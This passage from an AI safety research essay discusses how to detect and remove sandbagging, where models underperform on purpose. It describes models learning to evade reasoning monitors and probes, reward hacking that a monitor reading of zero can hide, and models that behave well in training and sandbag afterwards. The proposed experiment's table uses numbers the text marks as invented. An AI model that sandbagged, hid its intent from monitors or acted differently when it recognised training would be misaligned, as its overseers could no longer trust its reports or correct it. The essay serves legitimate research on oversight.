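Nanda's most useful argument is that a detector can be much less robust when behaving well also earns a higher reward. Training generally finds the easiest way to increase reward, so the detector only has to be harder to beat than good behavior is to learn. If beating the detector were the only way to increase reward, it would have to withstand every evasion strategy that training could produce. With sandbagging, honest effort usually earns the most reward, but a model that never tries can't discover this.

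The 2026 post goes further than Nanda and tentatively favours including some detectors in training while holding others out. Its argument depends on using several different detectors. In the OpenAI experiment, as reader Josh Levy noted, the monitor had access to the agent's reasoning but not its actions, so the agent only had to change what it wrote. If the monitor had had access to both, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both. The post also cites Anthropic's experiment with paired monitors, Cundy and Gleave's results on lying, and *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a FAR.AI study of models that cheat on coding tasks. Models in that study often learned to evade a probe, but strong KL regularisation combined with a large penalty produced honest ones. That remedy is less promising for underperformance, since the reference model may itself be sandbagging.

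Another idea from the post, which seems more relevant, comes from *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, where Kaufmann and colleagues divide the reward into a part that depends on the output and a part that depends on the reasoning trace. They find that a trace becomes less informative when the two parts conflict, as when a hack earns reward but the reasoning behind it is penalised. They predict no such harm when the parts are unrelated, and an improvement when they agree. A plan to fail doesn't help a model earn an ordinary task reward, so penalising such plans wouldn't conflict with that reward and should be safer than penalising reasoning about hacks. But if every rollout in a group fails, the task reward doesn't distinguish between them, and only the part that depends on the trace does. Nobody appears to have tested the framework in that situation.

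The post is also more cautious about deliberate sandbagging than its general conclusion suggests. It supports using monitors to train out careless work and reward hacking more than scheming, and says that developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it. Deliberate sandbagging counts as scheming. If a developer isn't sure whether a model is scheming, the post favours targeted training over a penalty alone. For example, a judge could describe the misbehaviour in general terms, and the developer could then train the model on principles that rule it out.

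Nearly everyone involved wants some detectors held out of training, so the two sides agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. They still disagree, partly about who bears the burden of proof. In reply to Nanda, Bronson Schoen complains that developers assume a technique is harmless until somebody shows that it hides misbehaviour. Nanda answers that such demonstrations are easy to run, and that internal methods are too varied to assume they will all break or all survive. The 2026 post even suggests that a developer with sufficiently diverse detectors might train against all of them. Its critics have the stronger argument here, because a developer who holds no detectors back cannot check whether the diversity worked.

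### Choosing what to hold back

A held-out detector is useful only if it catches cases that the training detector misses. Suppose each of two detectors catches 80 of 100 sandbagged rollouts. After training against one of them, the sandbagging that remains is mostly the kinds found in the 20 rollouts it missed. If the other detector's misses are unrelated to the first's, it would still catch about 16 of those 20. But if it also missed 15 of them, it would catch only 5, and its true positive rate would drop from 80% on the original sandbagging to 25% on what remains, even though neither detector had changed.

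This is hard to check in advance, and researchers disagree about which detectors share weaknesses. Nanda expects that after training against a fixed probe, a developer could train a new one that still works. Retraining the probe every hundred steps seems riskier, because it pushes the model towards having nothing for any probe to find. Nanda is also less worried about a probe that only affects the reward than about one that training can differentiate through, which lets the algorithm calculate exactly how to change the model's internal activity. One commenter expects the opposite, that differentiating through a probe would defeat only that probe, while evasion learned from rewards would carry over to others. Nanda replied that someone should run the experiment.

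A detector can also lose accuracy when it isn't used in the reward. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that penalising outputs alone can make reasoning traces look safer than the behaviour behind them, through the spillover described earlier. Training can therefore still affect a reasoning monitor's accuracy, even if the developer grades only answers and saves the monitor for the end.

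Once a developer trains a model against a detector, that detector's readings are no longer evidence of how the model behaves. Zhou and Tao (2026) showed how completely this can happen in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short programming problems, rewarding programs that passed one visible test and using hidden tests to check whether they solved the problem. Two of the monitors measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final answer, because most of the cheating in this setting used an answer that was available from the start.

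The researchers ran three seeds against each of these two monitors, and in all six runs the median score ended at exactly zero. Yet the share of rollouts that passed the visible test and failed a hidden one ranged from 9% to 94%. Changing only the random seed could move a run from near the bottom of that range to near the top. For one of the monitors, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average score.

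Zhou and Tao's third monitor, a probe, failed because of a setup mistake. They had validated it on activity at the end of the model's program, but the training code applied it after some extra text, where its score was almost zero from the first recorded step. All three runs ended with 95% to 97% of rollouts cheating. A developer can catch this kind of mistake by running the detector on known cases with the same code that training will use.

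Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a separate check on behaviour, and hidden tests provided one. Sandbagging has no equivalent, because a failed test doesn't show whether the model could have passed it, so the choice of held-out detector matters more. Of the three sandbagging detectors, the weaker-model baseline is the safest to use in training, since a model can satisfy it only by scoring higher. The reasoning monitor seems the most important to keep out of training, because it provides the most specific evidence of intent and a model can learn to satisfy it by changing a few sentences in its reasoning.

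### Training on good examples

Imitation avoids the problem at the root of exploration hacking, because the model has no say in which answers the developer trains it on.

According to Redwood Research, a model fine-tuned enough on examples should perform at their level or at the highest level it can imitate, whichever is lower. For instance, if a model trained on chess grandmasters' games still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably couldn't play that well before training either. If it now plays like a grandmaster, it may have been able to play even better, but imitation won't show how much better.

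Jang and colleagues tried imitation training on the locked models that had resisted reinforcement learning. For the model with web access, they used 2,560 examples of good tool use and put the evaluation tag on half of them. Accuracy on tagged biology questions rose from 80% to 98% after 10 training steps. On a separate virology test, the model returned to its original level within 60 steps.

The coding result is more surprising because the locked model had 14 billion parameters and learned from quality-filtered examples from a smaller model with 4 billion. The weakly locked version recovered after about 80 steps and the strongly locked one after about 100. Both ended up performing as well with the trigger as without it.

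Jang and colleagues call this a sense check, because a developer who suspects sandbagging often won't have complete examples of good work, and may have none for an ability that no trusted model or person has. Redwood Research adds that the long reasoning traces of current models are too expensive to obtain except from another reasoning model. Human examples can also mislead. A model might fail to hack into a computer the way a person would but succeed with an approach that suits it better, so a sandbagging model could hide the methods that humans don't use.

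### Weak examples followed by reinforcement learning

A developer with only mediocre examples can still use them to get reinforcement learning started. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested this on model organisms that sandbagged on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. The supervisors were weaker models that couldn't reliably judge the work.

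Imitating the answers of a moderately weaker supervisor was enough to restore the sandbagging model to nearly full performance. Imitating a much weaker supervisor ended the sandbagging but left the model short of its best, and reinforcement learning then closed the remaining gap.

Imitating a poor teacher fails on its own because the model has no better example to copy. Reinforcement learning on its own almost always taught the model to fool the weak grader, as described earlier.

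The earlier arithmetic on success rates helps explain why the order matters. If imitating a weak supervisor raises the success rate from 0.1% to 20%, the share of groups with a success to reinforce rises from under 1% to about 83%. The supervisor only has to be good enough to make real attempts common. It is less obvious why the model then stops exploiting the weak grader. Perhaps good solutions, once common, earn reward more reliably than persuasive wrong ones.

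A developer can also improve the examples before training on them. Redwood Research suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model and keeping the best. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of solving a problem, 16 attempts will include a solution about 81% of the time, though the developer still needs a way to recognise it. Redwood Research hopes that a little imitation would make the untrusted model explore more, which would give reinforcement learning better rollouts to work with.

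Good examples could also come from other untrusted models. In an ensemble, several models attempt the same tasks, and if one finds a good answer, the developer trains the rest on it. This works best when the models don't know which approach is best and each sticks to one approach to avoid finding out. If five models each pick one of ten approaches at random, there is a 41% chance that at least one picks the best. An ensemble helps much less when every model knows exactly what to avoid, such as a secret password. Models from the same developer may well avoid the same things.

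### When a model can recognise training

These remedies may all fail if a model can tell training from deployment, because it could work properly during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* calls this condition critical and reports that its model organisms could behave this way when they could distinguish the two settings.

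Redwood Research explains how fine-tuning could produce such a split. A sandbagging model has, in effect, a general policy on whether to sandbag and a specific policy for each kind of input. Training on good examples changes the model's behaviour on the training inputs, and a change to either policy would achieve that. The developer hopes to change the general policy, but might get a model that stops sandbagging only on inputs resembling the training data.

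The training data can be easy for the student to recognise. Answers from a weaker model may be well below what the student can do, and the student may be able to tell that it didn't write them. But a language model starts each conversation with no memory of the last, so the student would have to work out reliably, from the prompt alone, whether training had covered a similar case.

This difficulty didn't arise in Jang and colleagues' imitation experiment, because half of the training examples carried the tag instructing the model to underperform. Training therefore covered the situation in which the model sandbagged. A developer who doesn't know what triggers the sandbagging can't deliberately include the trigger in training. Leading models can also detect when they are being evaluated, according to research that Jang and colleagues cite, and might recognise training in the same way.

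Good performance in training is enough if the developer only wants to find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon, because the model has then shown the ability even if it sandbags later. But it achieves little by itself if the developer wants honest safety research from a deployed model. For that, the developer would have to make training prompts look like real work, ideally by drawing them from real work, and then compare scores on tasks that the model has no reason to associate with training.

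### An experiment that would test the detectors together

Much of the dispute is over whether training against one detector damages the others, which researchers could test. In the discussion of the 2026 post, a reader proposed a direct way to do so. Researchers would take a set of models with known hidden behaviours and several detectors for those behaviours, and train against one detector. They would then measure how much less often the behaviour occurs, and how much worse the other detectors have become at spotting it when it still does.

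*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) already covers something close to half of the experiment. It is a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The models at first confessed to these behaviours when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Some models learned only from examples of better answers, while others also received their own confessions as examples of what to avoid. The researchers then gave an AI investigator different tools and counted how often it identified the hidden behaviour.

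The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary chat. The best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. The benefit depended heavily on how the target had learned its behaviour. For models trained on documents about the behaviour, the investigator's success rate with this tool was 87% after the milder training against confessions and 83% after the harsher kind. The tool gave a modest gain on models that had learned from demonstrations and then had the milder training, but this gain largely disappeared after the harsher training.

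So training a model not to confess can weaken tools that don't rely on a confession. It isn't clear how far this applies to penalties in reinforcement learning, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained on fixed examples and added demonstrations of the hidden behaviour to preserve it.

For sandbagging, the natural starting point is a model like Jang and colleagues' coding model, which passes about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when the trigger is present. Researchers could train copies of it with the trigger present and vary only the penalty:

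| Penalty during training | How it enters the reward | Detectors held out |
|---|---|---|
| None | Task reward only | All three |
| Random | Subtracted from random rollouts, as often as the reasoning monitor flags them | All three |
| Reasoning monitor | Subtracted from each flagged rollout | Noise test, baseline, a monitor that reads only the code |
| Weaker-model baseline | Grows with each rollout's shortfall in tests passed | Noise test, reasoning monitor |
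| Noise test | Gap measured on each noised copy, using evolution strategies | Baseline, reasoning monitor |

The random penalty would show whether any change comes from what the monitor detects or just from losing reward. The noise test also needs a control without a penalty, because evolution strategies might break the lock even without one. With that control, the experiment has six versions.

Each version should use both a weakly and a strongly locked model, and several random seeds. Zhou and Tao point out that with three seeds per method, even a perfect split (three against none) gives a p-value of 0.1. With four seeds per method, a perfect split gives about 0.03. Six versions, two lock strengths and four seeds make 48 training runs. That is feasible for a model this size, although the noise penalty would use far more computing power than the rest.

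To measure underperformance, the researchers would compare the model's scores with and without the trigger. They should check that the gap hasn't closed because the score without the trigger fell, which would mean that training had damaged the model's ability instead of stopping the underperformance. If the model scores low, training it at the end to imitate good examples would show whether it could still do the work.

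To measure the detectors, the researchers should use only problems that the model reliably solves without the trigger, so that they don't count an ordinary failure as a missed case of sandbagging. They could set each monitor's threshold using honest weaker models and keep it fixed. About 80 sandbagged rollouts before training and 80 after would usually be enough to detect a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 60%, if the rollouts were independent. The noise test gives one result per model rather than per rollout, so for that test the researchers would track how much noise raises the model's score.

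For the version that penalises the reasoning monitor's flags, the results might look like one of these (the numbers are invented):

| Result | Score with the trigger | Failures flagged by the training monitor | Failures flagged by the code-only monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 80% | 80% |
| The model starts trying | 62 | Too few to measure | Too few to measure |
| It evades one monitor | 22 | 5% | 75% |
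| It evades both | 22 | 5% | 10% |

If the model evaded only the monitor it trained against, developers could use some detectors in training and still trust the others. If it also evaded a monitor kept out of training, holding detectors out would offer much less protection than MacDermott's argument implies.

Comparing weakly and strongly locked models would test the selection argument. If the argument is right, weakly locked models will mostly start trying, with or without a penalty, and strongly locked models will keep failing while the detector flags them less often. If strongly locked models started trying under the penalty but not under the task reward alone, the argument would be wrong about the models it was meant to explain.
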